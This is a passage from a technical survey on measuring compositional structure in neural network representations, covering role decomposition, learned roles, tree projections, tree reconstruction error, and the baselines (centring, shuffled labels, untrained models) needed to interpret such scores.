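Here "flatten" turns the table into one long vector. On the right-hand side, each role in effect multiplies its filler by its own matrix. If all symbols share one role, this is additive composition. If the roles are positions in a tree and the role vectors have enough dimensions, the matrices can be the products $A^2$, $AB$, $BA$ and $B^2$ that linear composition uses, or any others.

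McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, on sequences of up to six digits. An encoder turned the digits into a vector, and a decoder produced the output from that vector. To judge an approximation, they fed it to the unchanged decoder and counted how often the output was right. They call this *substitution accuracy*. It has a clearer meaning than a raw distance, because it depends on whether the differences matter to the decoder. These are the averages over five networks for each task:

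| Task | Place from left | Place from right | Both places | Neighbouring digits | Tree position | One shared role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An evaluator who tried only positions counted from the right would have found almost no structure in the copying network. For sorting, where input order doesn't matter, giving every item the same role worked nearly as well as the other schemes, so the network had presumably learned to discard the order.

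Schemes with more roles have more freedom. For sequences of up to six digits, counting places from one end gives 6 roles and combining the counts from both ends gives 21, so "both places" had an advantage over either count alone. But a large number of roles doesn't guarantee a good fit, since the scheme that uses pairs of neighbours has up to 121 and usually did much worse. The matrix $M$ was essential in tests on the reversing network, where accuracy never exceeded 0.001 without it and reached 0.99 with it.

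For a network that built its vectors along a tree, tree positions gave 0.96 for copying, and every other scheme gave less than 0.10. The trees came from an arbitrary rule that repeatedly joined the smallest digit to its right-hand neighbour, but the network received them as part of its input. For a network that read and wrote in both directions, no scheme got above 0.18. This network may have used a scheme that McCoy and colleagues didn't try, or no consistent scheme, since it copied only 83% of sequences correctly.

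They also approximated four networks that turn English sentences into vectors. Fitting the fillers from scratch worked poorly, so they used each network's own word vectors and learned a matrix to adjust them. The errors below are fractions of the error on random vectors:

| Network | One shared role | Tree position |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.18 |
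| Stanford sentiment model | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Word order and syntax improved the fit most for the last two networks, which both build their vectors along trees. McCoy and colleagues suggest that all four networks represent a sentence mostly as an unordered collection of words, with some incomplete structure.

A test that requires no fitting supports the second half of this claim. If a network records each word's position counting from the left, its representation of "I see now" minus that of "I see" should equal its representation of "you know now" minus that of "you know", because both differences leave only "now" in third place. Other analogies test other schemes, and in all four networks the analogies that require word order to be irrelevant held least well.

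### Learning the roles

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, removed the need to list role schemes in advance. Their system, ROLE, has a dictionary of 50 role vectors. A recurrent network reads the input and assigns each word a weighted mixture of these roles. The rest works as in McCoy and colleagues' method. Training minimises the distance to the target network's vectors, with penalties for mixing several roles in one word and for giving two words in a sentence the same role.

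They tested ROLE on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump opposite left", which a network translates into a series of actions. The target network got 98.5% of test commands right. Among the hand-made schemes, the one based on neighbouring words had a substitution accuracy of 44.0%, and no other exceeded 10.7%. ROLE reached 94.8%, and a version that gave each word exactly one role reached 92.4%.

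The target network's vector for a command is therefore very nearly a sum of contributions from its words. Soulos and colleagues also edited these vectors. They subtracted the contribution of "opposite", added that of "around", and checked whether the decoder carried out the new command. It usually did, even after several replacements in a row. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because replacing individual parts changed the decoder's output as predicted.

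But a learned role can depend on more than a word's place in the sequence or tree. The last word of a command gets role 28 if "and" follows and role 8 if "after" follows. So "twice" contributes differently to "walk twice and jump" than to "walk twice after jump", which a fixed linear composition function doesn't allow. Because the network that assigns roles reads the whole input, it can carry information between parts that the composition function was supposed to keep separate. With unlimited roles, it could give the first word a different role in every sentence and turn the fit into a lookup table.

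ROLE stayed well short of that. It used only 16 of the 50 roles, and Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules by hand that exactly predict its choices for 98.7% of commands, including those in the test set. The commands contain about 150,000 words in all, so a list with a separate rule for every word in every context would have been far longer. The structure is real but more intricate than SCAN's own grammar, which the researchers suggest may help explain why such networks often fail on commands unlike those in training.

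ROLE gave little evidence of structure in the four English sentence encoders. For Skip-thought, its error was slightly higher than that of a scheme that gives every word the same role. ROLE could have imitated that scheme, but its penalties discourage this. Even a learned scheme therefore includes assumptions about what structure should look like.

### Searching for the best tree

*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) searches over trees instead of roles. The method applies to transformers, in which a word's vector can draw on every other word in the sentence. In a strictly tree-shaped computation, the vector for "red apples" depends only on those two words. The method therefore compares each phrase's vector in the full sentence with its vector when the transformer can attend only to words within the phrase.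 The distance between the two vectors is the phrase's *span contextual invariance*, or SCI, and a low value means that context has little effect.

A tree's score is the sum of the SCI values of its phrases. Suppose that in "red apples are delicious" the values are 0.1 for "red apples", 0.2 for "are delicious" and 0.4 for "apples are delicious". The tree ⟨⟨red, apples⟩, ⟨are, delicious⟩⟩ scores 0.3, and ⟨red, ⟨apples, ⟨are, delicious⟩⟩⟩ scores 0.6. (Single words are left out because they add the same amount to every tree.) Because the score is a sum, standard parsing algorithms can find the lowest-scoring tree efficiently. Murty and colleagues use a faster approximation that starts from the whole sentence and repeatedly takes the lowest-scoring split.

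They prove that the minimum sum of SCI values is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-shaped approximation to the transformer, over all trees and all settings of a tree-shaped network. The proof uses the fact that a large enough network can output exactly the blocked-attention vector for every phrase in the data, which makes its total error equal to the sum of the SCI values.

Such a network may be a lookup table, because the proof puts no limit on the composition function. The method therefore tests whether phrases have stable representations, not whether "red apples" has any regular relation to "red" and "apples". A model that gave each phrase an arbitrary vector, unaffected by context, would have an error of zero.

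Murty and colleagues' tree score is the average cost of random trees minus the cost of the chosen tree, so a model that ignores context scores zero. A model that adds up fixed word vectors has an additive TRE of zero under every tree, which is the best possible value. Its tree score is also zero, but a higher tree score means the model is more tree-like. The model does well on TRE but not on the tree score because TRE measures how well a given tree fits, while the tree score measures how much better the chosen tree fits than random trees.

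The experiments trained transformers to translate sentences into logical forms or to carry out nested operations on lists. The tree score rose during training for seven of the eight encoders. It also tracked accuracy on new combinations more closely than ordinary test accuracy did, on the two datasets where they were compared. In six of the eight encoders, adding noise to one word disturbed another word in the same phrase more than an equally distant word outside it, so the trees partly reflect how information moves through the model.

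The evidence that these trees match the correct grammar is weaker. The table gives the percentage agreement with the correct trees (an F1 score):

| Dataset | Trees from the transformer | Always branch right | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (artificial English) | 75.6 | 75.2 | 44.9 |
| M-PCFGSET (list operations) | 46.5 | 58.1 | 26.8 |
| GeoQuery (questions about US geography) | 48.0 | 69.7 | 41.0 |

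Always branching right, which requires no model, did better than the transformer's trees on two datasets and almost as well on the third. The transformer's trees also had an advantage, because Murty and colleagues used the correct trees to choose the stage of training and the layer above which they blocked attention. The search itself doesn't need the correct trees.

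## Reading a score: distance, scale and baselines

An agreement of 48.0% with the correct trees is poor when always branching right gets 69.7%. TRE values need the same kind of comparison. An error of 0.25 can be small for one model and large for another, and a cosine similarity of 0.99 can come from a fit that captures nothing about the parts.

### Constant vectors and changes of scale

A model that gives every input the same vector has a TRE of zero, as does the speaker that sends aaaa for every object. Networks can have a milder form of this problem early in training. In Andreas's image-classification experiment, TRE started low because the representations encoded little about the differences between inputs, then rose and fell again. An evaluator who compared an early checkpoint with one near the TRE peak would conclude that training had made the model less compositional.

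The score also depends on the scale of the vectors. If we halve every vector in the two-by-two example, the best reconstructions halve too. The mean Euclidean error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.0625, even though the structure is the same.

We can expose both problems by normalising the error, that is, dividing it by the error of a fit that ignores the derivations. With squared distance, the best such fit predicts the average vector for every object, and its error is the variance of the representations. In the two-by-two example the average is (1, 1.5) and the variance is 3.75, so the additive fit leaves 0.25/3.75, or 6.7%, of the variance unexplained. Halving the vectors doesn't change this figure. For the constant representation the ratio is 0/0, because there is no variance to explain.

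Many researchers instead scale each vector to length 1, but this can destroy additive structure. Suppose the red square is (1, 0), the red circle (2, 0), the blue square (0, 1) and the blue circle (1, 1). These vectors are additive, because changing a square to a circle always adds (1, 0). After scaling, both red objects are (1, 0), while the blue square is (0, 1) and the blue circle is (0.71, 0.71), so changing the shape now affects only the blue objects' vectors. Dividing every vector by the same number keeps them additive.

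### A large shared component

Cosine distance ignores length, but a component that all the vectors share can hide a complete failure. The product code gives +1 to red squares and blue circles and −1 to the other two objects, and addition can't fit it at all under ⟨colour, shape⟩. Putting a 10 in front of each number gives the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the least-squares fit reconstructs every object as (10, 0). The cosine similarity between (10, 0) and either vector is 10/√101, or about 0.995, so the error is only about 0.005 even though the fit misses the only coordinate that distinguishes the objects.

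The control for this is *centring*, which means subtracting the average vector from all the representations. That leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), for which the best reconstruction is (0, 0), and the squared error equals the whole variance. (Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so after centring it is safer to report the unexplained share of the variance.)

Shared components this large are common in language models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across six representative models. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.99, so we could "reconstruct" one of its vectors with another picked at random and get a nearly perfect score. Centring can lower similarity a great deal. In *Measuring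 Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), it reduced the similarity between average text embeddings at consecutive time steps from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

The typical cosine distance also differs widely between models. In *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality*, Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors of words with those of near-synonyms, such as "black" and "dark". When they used the vector of a marker at the start of the text, the average distance was 0.604 for Sentence-BERT and 0.002 for DeBERTa. An error of 0.01 would be excellent for Sentence-BERT, but for DeBERTa it is five times the average distance between near-synonyms. Wold and colleagues therefore compare each score with a baseline from the same sentence.

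Comparison with unrelated items can even reverse a ranking. In Nagar and colleagues' study of compound words, BERT had the highest raw similarities. They also measured how far the distribution of similarities under addition differed from that of random pairs of compounds, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). BERT scored 0.289, while the three newer models scored between 0.819 and 0.829.

Centring removes only what is constant, so a few directions can still hold most of the variance. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98% of the variance at one layer of Qwen3-8B. A fit that predicted those two correctly and explained nothing else would leave just 2% of the variance unexplained. For such a model, we should also compute the error in the remaining directions.

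### When the whole is an average of its parts

Many text models compute a vector for each token and average these into a sentence vector. This method, called *mean pooling*, is the most widely used according to *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025), and *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists Sentence-BERT among the models that use it.

Suppose a model represents a phrase by averaging its token vectors, each word is one token, and a word's vector doesn't depend on the other words. The vector for "red square" is then half the vector for "red" plus half the vector for "square". Additive composition fits all such phrases exactly, even if the word vectors are random, so a TRE of zero shows only that the model averages. In a transformer, each token's vector depends on its context, so additivity is only partly built in.

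In *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026) added the same sounds to two different scenes and checked whether the scenes' vectors changed in the same direction. A downsampled copy of the waveform, which involves no learning, got a perfect score of 1.00 because sound waves add up physically.

To find out how much of a low error comes from the architecture, we can compute TRE for an untrained model with the same architecture and pooling. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the weights from before the first training step. They also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the vectors for individual tokens. If TRE stays low only when the trained token vectors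 are kept, the model needs those vectors to get a low TRE but doesn't need trained layers above them.

Random controls often do better than expected. Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, and found that in many settings the usual quality scores were similar for trained and random transformers. Earlier, in *No Training Required*, Wieting (2019) fed pretrained word vectors into random sentence encoders and found that trained encoders outperformed them by surprisingly little on classification tasks.

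### Shuffling the derivations

A *permuted baseline* keeps all the representations and derivations but shuffles which derivation goes with which representation. We then refit the primitives and compute the error. The shuffled data have the same average vector, scale and number of free vectors as the real data, so any difference in error must come from the pairing.

In the two-by-two example, there are 24 ways to assign the four derivations to the four vectors. Each assignment gives an error of 0.25, 1.25 or 2.25, the same three values we found earlier when we described the objects by different pairs of attributes. These errors are equally common, so the permuted baseline is their average, 1.25, which is five times the real error. But a third of the shuffles have the same error as the real pairing, so four objects are too few for statistical evidence.

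With more objects we can't try every shuffle, so we draw a random sample of $N$ and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real pairing}}{N + 1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same formula for comparing a trained network with randomised ones. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. With 100 shuffles, $p$ can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099, however large the effect is.

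Beating the permuted baseline shows that the representations are related to the derivations, but even an untrained model can do this. Mean-pooled random word vectors would beat their permuted baseline easily, because averaging makes them additive and shuffling destroys that additivity. The untrained model is therefore still a necessary control.

### Leaving combinations out of the fit

Andreas's TRE is an *in-sample* error because we compute it on the same items we used to fit the primitives. In *held-out reconstruction*, we leave out one or more combinations, fit the primitives to the rest, and predict the ones we left out.

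If we leave out the blue circle in the two-by-two example, the additive model fits the other three objects exactly. It predicts the blue circle as the blue square plus the red circle minus the red square, which is (0, 0) + (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2). The actual vector is (0, 4), so the error is 2, compared with 0.5 in the full fit. Leaving out each of the other objects in turn also gives an error of 2, so the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 4. Predicting each object as the average of the other three gives a mean squared error of 6.67, so the additive fit is still better, but by a smaller margin than the in-sample figures suggest.

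For least squares there is a general rule. If $h$ is the item's *leverage*, a measure of how strongly its own vector affects its reconstruction, then leaving the item out multiplies its error by $1/(1-h)$. In a complete table, $h$ is the number of effective primitives divided by the number of combinations. We can use this to compare the two errors on pure noise, expressed as multiples of the noise's variance:

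| Table | Effective primitives | Combinations | In-sample squared error | Held-out squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 5 × 5 | 9 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 25 × 25 | 49 | 625 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

On noise, extra freedom in the fit lowers the in-sample error but raises the held-out error. The two errors nearly agree in large tables, but in small tables the in-sample error is hard to interpret without a permuted baseline, which at least fits shuffled data with the same freedom.

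In-sample TRE measures how closely a set of primitives can describe the representations in the dataset, which may be all we want if the dataset contains every combination that interests us. Held-out error estimates how well we could predict the model's representation of another combination from those we already have. In both cases the model processes every input, and it may well have been trained on the "held-out" combinations. Accurate held-out reconstruction therefore isn't the same as compositional generalization, which concerns the model's behaviour on combinations that were not in its training data.

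### Sentences labelled with concepts

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, combined held-out reconstruction with a permuted baseline. They used 2,458 sentences from a dataset of conversations with digital assistants. Each sentence is labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, which appear in 90 different combinations. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark is labelled "location", "theater name" and "genre".

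They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts. Leaving out one combination at a time, they fitted a vector for each concept to the rest by least squares, then predicted the missing combination's vector as the sum of its concept vectors. Holding out combinations was essential here because an in-sample fit, with up to 47 free vectors for 90 combinations, could account for about half of the squared length of pure noise.

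They scored the predictions by cosine similarity and by retrieval, meaning how often the correct vector was among the five closest to the prediction. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The permuted scores are averages over 100 shuffles:

| Embedding | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Retrieval, real | Retrieval, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| GPT (OpenAI's embedding model) | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
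| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

All three models beat their baselines clearly, but their order depends on how we read the numbers. Llama has the highest cosine similarity and the smallest gain over the permuted baseline. A small gain may be all that is possible, though, when the baseline is already at 0.815. For comparisons between layers and training stages, Guo and colleagues therefore use a normalised score,

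$$\frac{\text{real} - \text{permuted}}{1 - \text{permuted}},$$

which equals one minus the ratio of the real error to the permuted error under cosine distance. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for SBERT and GPT and 0.65 for Llama, which puts Llama first again, although it is last on retrieval.

The averaging limits what we can conclude from these results. Each combination had about 27 sentences on average, and taking the mean of their embeddings removes much of what the labels don't specify, such as which cinema the speaker named. The concept vectors predict this mean well, but they would do worse on any single sentence. SBERT and Llama also use mean pooling, so some additivity is built in.

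Guo and colleagues repeated the test for each layer of SBERT:

| Layer | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Normalised | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

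They describe an abrupt drop in compositionality at the last layer. Raw similarity falls from 0.941 to 0.776, but the permuted baseline falls twice as far, so most of the drop comes from the last layer's vectors being less crowded together. The normalised score and retrieval also decline, but only to about the level of the early layers. Raw scores barely change from layer 1 to layer 5, so they don't show the steady improvement over that range either.

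The results for BERT at different stages of training are stranger. Here Guo and colleagues took each sentence's vector from the marker at its start:

| Training steps | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Normalised | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
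| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The untrained network has the highest cosine similarity, 0.9884, and shuffling the concepts lowers it by only 0.0002. Without this permuted baseline, the network would look the most compositional. Guo and colleagues conclude that its vectors are poorly differentiated and don't capture relationships between concepts.

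The first half of that conclusion is right, but the retrieval score contradicts the second. Predictions for the untrained network retrieved the correct combination 44% of the time, against 4% after shuffling, and the model with a million steps of training did no better. The vectors are very close together, but the small differences between them still depend on the concepts. This is probably because an untrained transformer passes on some information about its input words, and sentences with the same concepts tend to share words. Such differences barely affect cosine similarity, while retrieval only requires the correct vector to be closer to the prediction than most of the others.

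Guo and colleagues also say that compositionality increases steadily over training. Raw similarity rises after 20,000 steps, but so does the permuted baseline, and the normalised score stays between 0.46 and 0.52 from then on. The Euclidean error went from 29.4 before training to 65.5 at 20,000 steps and 21.1 at the end, but without a measure of the vectors' scale at each stage, we can't tell how much of the change reflects compositional structure.

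The same test on word2vec approximates the vector for "weightily", for example, as the sum of vectors for "weight", "y" and "ly". The cosine similarity was 0.44, about half of Llama's with shuffled concepts, but higher than in any of the word2vec shuffles. A low similarity can therefore be evidence of some additive structure even when a higher one from another model is not, though 0.44 also means that the sums of root and suffix vectors fail to capture much of the word vectors.

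### Recordings with several sounds

Any model that gives similar vectors to inputs with similar labels will beat the permuted baseline, whether or not each label makes a consistent contribution. In the conversation data, many combinations share most of their concepts, so we might predict the vector for a missing combination quite well by copying the vector for the most similar one.

Two of the same researchers, with other colleagues, added this control in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* (Xue, Guo et al., 2026), which tested three audio models on two datasets. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT learned from speech, while CLAP learned to match many kinds of audio with text. FSD50K has clips with labels from 200 classes of sound in 1,289 combinations. CHiME-Home has four-second recordings from a home, with labels from seven classes in 66 combinations.

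As before, the researchers averaged the vectors for each combination and fitted a vector for each label. When they left out one combination at a time, all three models beat the permuted baseline on both datasets. On FSD50K, though, HuBERT beat it only narrowly, with a cosine similarity of 0.968 against 0.957 for the best of 100 shuffles, while CLAP scored 0.686 against 0.270.

They then held out about 20% of the combinations at once, in 20 random splits, and made sure that every label still occurred in the remaining data. Their *label-overlap baseline* predicts a held-out combination from the combinations whose labels overlap most with its own. Overlap is the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels in the two sets together, so {dog, traffic, speech} overlaps with {dog, traffic} by 2/3 and with {dog, music} by 1/4. One version copies the vector with the greatest overlap,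 and another averages all the training vectors, weighted by overlap. Xue and colleagues report whichever does better on each measure. In the table, each cell gives the scores for adding the label vectors, for the permuted baseline and for label overlap:

| Dataset | Model | Cosine | Similarity pattern (CKA) | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD50K | CLAP | 0.67 / 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.04 / 0.52 |
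| FSD50K | HuBERT | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.14 |
| FSD50K | Wav2Vec2 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.11 |
| CHiME-Home | CLAP | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.63 / 0.66 |
| CHiME-Home | HuBERT | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.42 |
| CHiME-Home | Wav2Vec2 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.41 / 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.45 |

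After centring, CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the predicted vectors with the pattern among the real ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

On FSD50K, CLAP does better than both baselines on every measure, including two that the table leaves out. This is good evidence that individual sounds make fairly consistent contributions to CLAP's vectors. However, the margin over label overlap is modest. Just borrowing from similar combinations achieves most of the improvement from 0.27 to 0.67.

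HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 have cosines above 0.9 on FSD50K but do worse than label overlap on all the measures. The fit may explain part of this. A prediction with a cosine of 0.96 and the best possible length would miss by about 28% of the vector's length, but HuBERT's relative error is 42%, so many of its predictions must be too long or too short. Xue and colleagues didn't centre the FSD50K data, so the label vectors also have to supply the shared component. Clips with more labels then tend to get longer predictions, while a borrowed vector already has about the right length. On CHiME-Home, where they did centre the data, HuBERT's relative error of 13% is about what its cosine implies. But length errors can't explain the whole gap on FSD50K, because the speech models also do no better than label overlap there on cosine similarity, which ignores length.

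The CHiME-Home results are less decisive. Each split had only about 13 held-out combinations, so guessing would retrieve the correct vector within five tries 38% of the time, compared with 2% for FSD50K. Retrieval scores from pools of different sizes therefore aren't comparable. CLAP is again ahead on every measure, but its CKA score is only 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the permuted baseline. The speech models are below the permuted baseline on CKA and roughly level with it on the other measures.

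Chen and colleagues also tested CLAP but ranked it much lower. They adapted TRE to synthetic scenes of one to four sounds, using fitted vectors for attributes such as pitch and loudness and a small transformer to combine the sounds. On 1,000 held-out scenes, the seven encoders had cosine similarities between 0.87 and 0.99, and CLAP was fifth with 0.90. The only baselines were random vectors, which scored 0.00, and the downsampled waveform, which scored 0.23. Neither baseline can detect a component that all of an encoder's vectors share.

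Their other test, which adds the same sounds to two scenes, does remove such a component because it compares differences between vectors. On that test, the seven encoders scored between 0.26 and 0.41, and CLAP came third. The two tests measure different things, so the change in rank isn't conclusive, but CLAP's vectors may simply be less close together than those of the encoders above it. On FSD50K, CLAP had the lowest raw similarity of the three models and by far the largest gain over shuffled labels.

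## What a low error does and does not show about a model

If a model's additive TRE is low, and much lower than for shuffled derivations or an untrained copy of the network, then its vectors lie close to sums of one vector per primitive, for the inputs and derivations we used. This does not show that similar inputs have similar representations, or that the model computes its answers from the parts.

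A low error doesn't show that a model represents every distinction in the derivations. If a model represents only shape, red squares and blue squares share a vector. Additive composition under ⟨colour, shape⟩ then fits exactly, with equal vectors for red and blue, so TRE is zero even though the model has discarded colour. Comparing the error with a permuted baseline wouldn't reveal this, because the shape labels alone are enough to bring the error below the baseline. We can check by comparing the fitted vectors for red and blue, or by removing colour from the derivations and seeing whether the error rises.

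*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own method, which fits a vector for each symbol and each position. If a model records positions by counting from the left, a scheme that counts from both ends will still fit it perfectly. A good fit means that the scheme captures what the model represents, but the scheme may also contain information that the model does not represent.

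### Similar inputs and similar representations

Andreas proves a result that connects TRE with topographic similarity, the correlation between distances between derivations and distances between representations. The distance between two derivations, written $\Delta(d, d')$, is their *tree edit distance*. This is roughly the number of primitives we have to change, add or delete to turn one tree into the other. For ⟨red, square⟩ and ⟨blue, square⟩ it is 1, and for ⟨red, square⟩ and ⟨blue, circle⟩ it is 2. (The printed definition gives identical primitives a distance of 1 and different ones a distance of 0, but the proof needs the reverse.)

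Proposition 1 states that if no input has an error above $\varepsilon$, then

$$\delta(f(x), f(x')) \le \Delta(d, d') + 2\varepsilon.$$

It has three conditions:

1. The fitted vectors of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. Every fitted vector is at most 1 away from a zero element, which changes nothing when we compose it with something else.
3. Composition doesn't magnify differences, so $\delta(\theta_1 * \theta_2,\, \theta_3 * \theta_4) \le \delta(\theta_1, \theta_3) + \delta(\theta_2, \theta_4)$.

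The proof first bounds the distance between the two reconstructions. By the first condition, changing one primitive into another moves a reconstruction by at most 1. Deleting a branch means replacing it with the zero element, and by the second and third conditions a branch of three primitives, for example, is at most 3 away from zero. The third condition also means that the effects of changes in different branches at most add up. Applying these bounds from the leaves up shows that the two reconstructions are at most $\Delta(d, d')$ apart. Since $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are each within $\varepsilon$ of their reconstructions, they are at most $\Delta(d, d') + 2\varepsilon$ apart by the triangle inequality.

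The limit of 1 only sets the unit of distance. If the limit is $c$ instead, the bound becomes $c\,\Delta(d, d') + 2\varepsilon$. In the original two-by-two table, the fitted vectors for red and blue are about 2.2 apart, and those for square and circle are 3 apart. We never have to compare a colour with a shape there, so we can take $c = 3$. The least-squares fit is off by 0.5 for every object, so two objects that share a colour or a shape can be at most 3 + 1 = 4 apart. The blue square at (0, 0) and the blue circle at (0, 4) are exactly 4 apart.

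None of Andreas's experiments meets the conditions as stated. Two use cosine distance, which violates the triangle inequality and is undefined for the zero vector. The third uses linear composition, $A\theta + B\theta'$, which has no zero element unless $A$ and $B$ are both identity matrices, which makes it ordinary addition. That experiment can do without a zero element because all its derivations have the same shape, so we never need to delete a branch. But we would still have to check that the learned matrices don't stretch distances.

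The bound also works in only one direction. Inputs with similar derivations must have similar representations, but inputs with very different derivations may have similar representations too. Andreas's example is a model that represents arithmetic expressions by their results. For instance, it represents the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 as 0, 1, 1 and 2. Additive composition fits these representations exactly, so TRE is zero. Four of the six pairs of sums differ in one number, and their results are 1 apart. The other two pairs differ in both numbers. The results of 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are 2 apart, while those of 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are equal, so the average for these pairs is also 1. Topographic similarity, the correlation between the two kinds of distance, is therefore zero even though the representation is perfectly compositional.

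"Similar" here means only that the derivations share most of their primitives. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" are one edit apart, however different their meanings are.

### Phrases that people find compositional

In the noun-compound experiment, Andreas tested whether TRE can identify the phrases that people consider compositional. Andreas trained word vectors on 250 million words of *New York Times* text using FastText, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Andreas treated each test phrase as a single word, so "nest egg" had its own vector, as well as those for "nest" and "egg". People in an earlier study had rated how compositional these phrases were from 0 to 5, giving low scores to phrases like "gravy train" and high scores to phrases like "graduate student".

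With additive composition and cosine distance, this gave the correlation of −0.34 mentioned earlier (p < 0.01). The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest included "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg".

These examples are persuasive, but they come from the two ends of the list. A correlation of this size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings. Assuming roughly normal distributions, if we pick two phrases at random, the one with the lower error will have the higher compositionality rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is good evidence that error and ratings are related, but we can't use TRE to decide whether a particular phrase is an idiom.

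Fitting the primitives probably contributed little here. Suppose neither word of a phrase occurs in any other phrase on the list. With squared distance, the fit divides the gap between the phrase's vector and the sum of the word vectors equally among the phrase and its two words. TRE for the phrase is then one ninth of the squared gap, so such phrases rank in the same order as they would with the original word vectors. Cosine distance may not give exactly the same ranking, but the squared-distance case helps explain why Andreas could reproduce Salehi and colleagues' result.

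We should also expect the error to disagree somewhat with human judgments. A phrase has a low error if it occurs in the contexts we would expect from its words, whereas people judge whether its meaning follows from its words. Both can also depend on how common the phrase is, and Liu and Neubig found only weak correlations between them after controlling for frequency.

### Errors that rise and fall during training

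Andreas also used TRE to study how networks learn. According to the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015, a network first reduces its errors and then compresses its representations. During compression, the *mutual information* between inputs and representations falls, which means that a representation contains less information about the input that produced it. Andreas suggested that compression makes representations compositional, because the network keeps the attributes that matter for its decisions and discards the rest.

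The network was the image classifier that sees two pictures of a concept and judges whether a third one fits. It combines the two examples into a single vector, and this was the representation that Andreas analysed. After training on 9,000 sets of three pictures, the network reached an average accuracy of 75.2% over ten runs. (It couldn't reach 100%, because two examples don't always settle what the concept is.)

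TRE and mutual information both started low, rose together, and fell together after mutual information peaked. Their correlation was 0.70 over the ten runs and 0.71 in the second half of training alone. The reported p-value for the 0.70 correlation is below $10^{-10}$, but ten independent points with that correlation would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the calculation must have counted many checkpoints in each run as separate observations. The pattern is still clear, but we have much less independent evidence for it than such a small p-value would normally indicate.

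Andreas concludes that the results are consistent with the hypothesis. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that both quantities rise and fall with how much the representations differ from one another. Andreas already explains the low starting values this way, and the same explanation can account for the rest of the curve.

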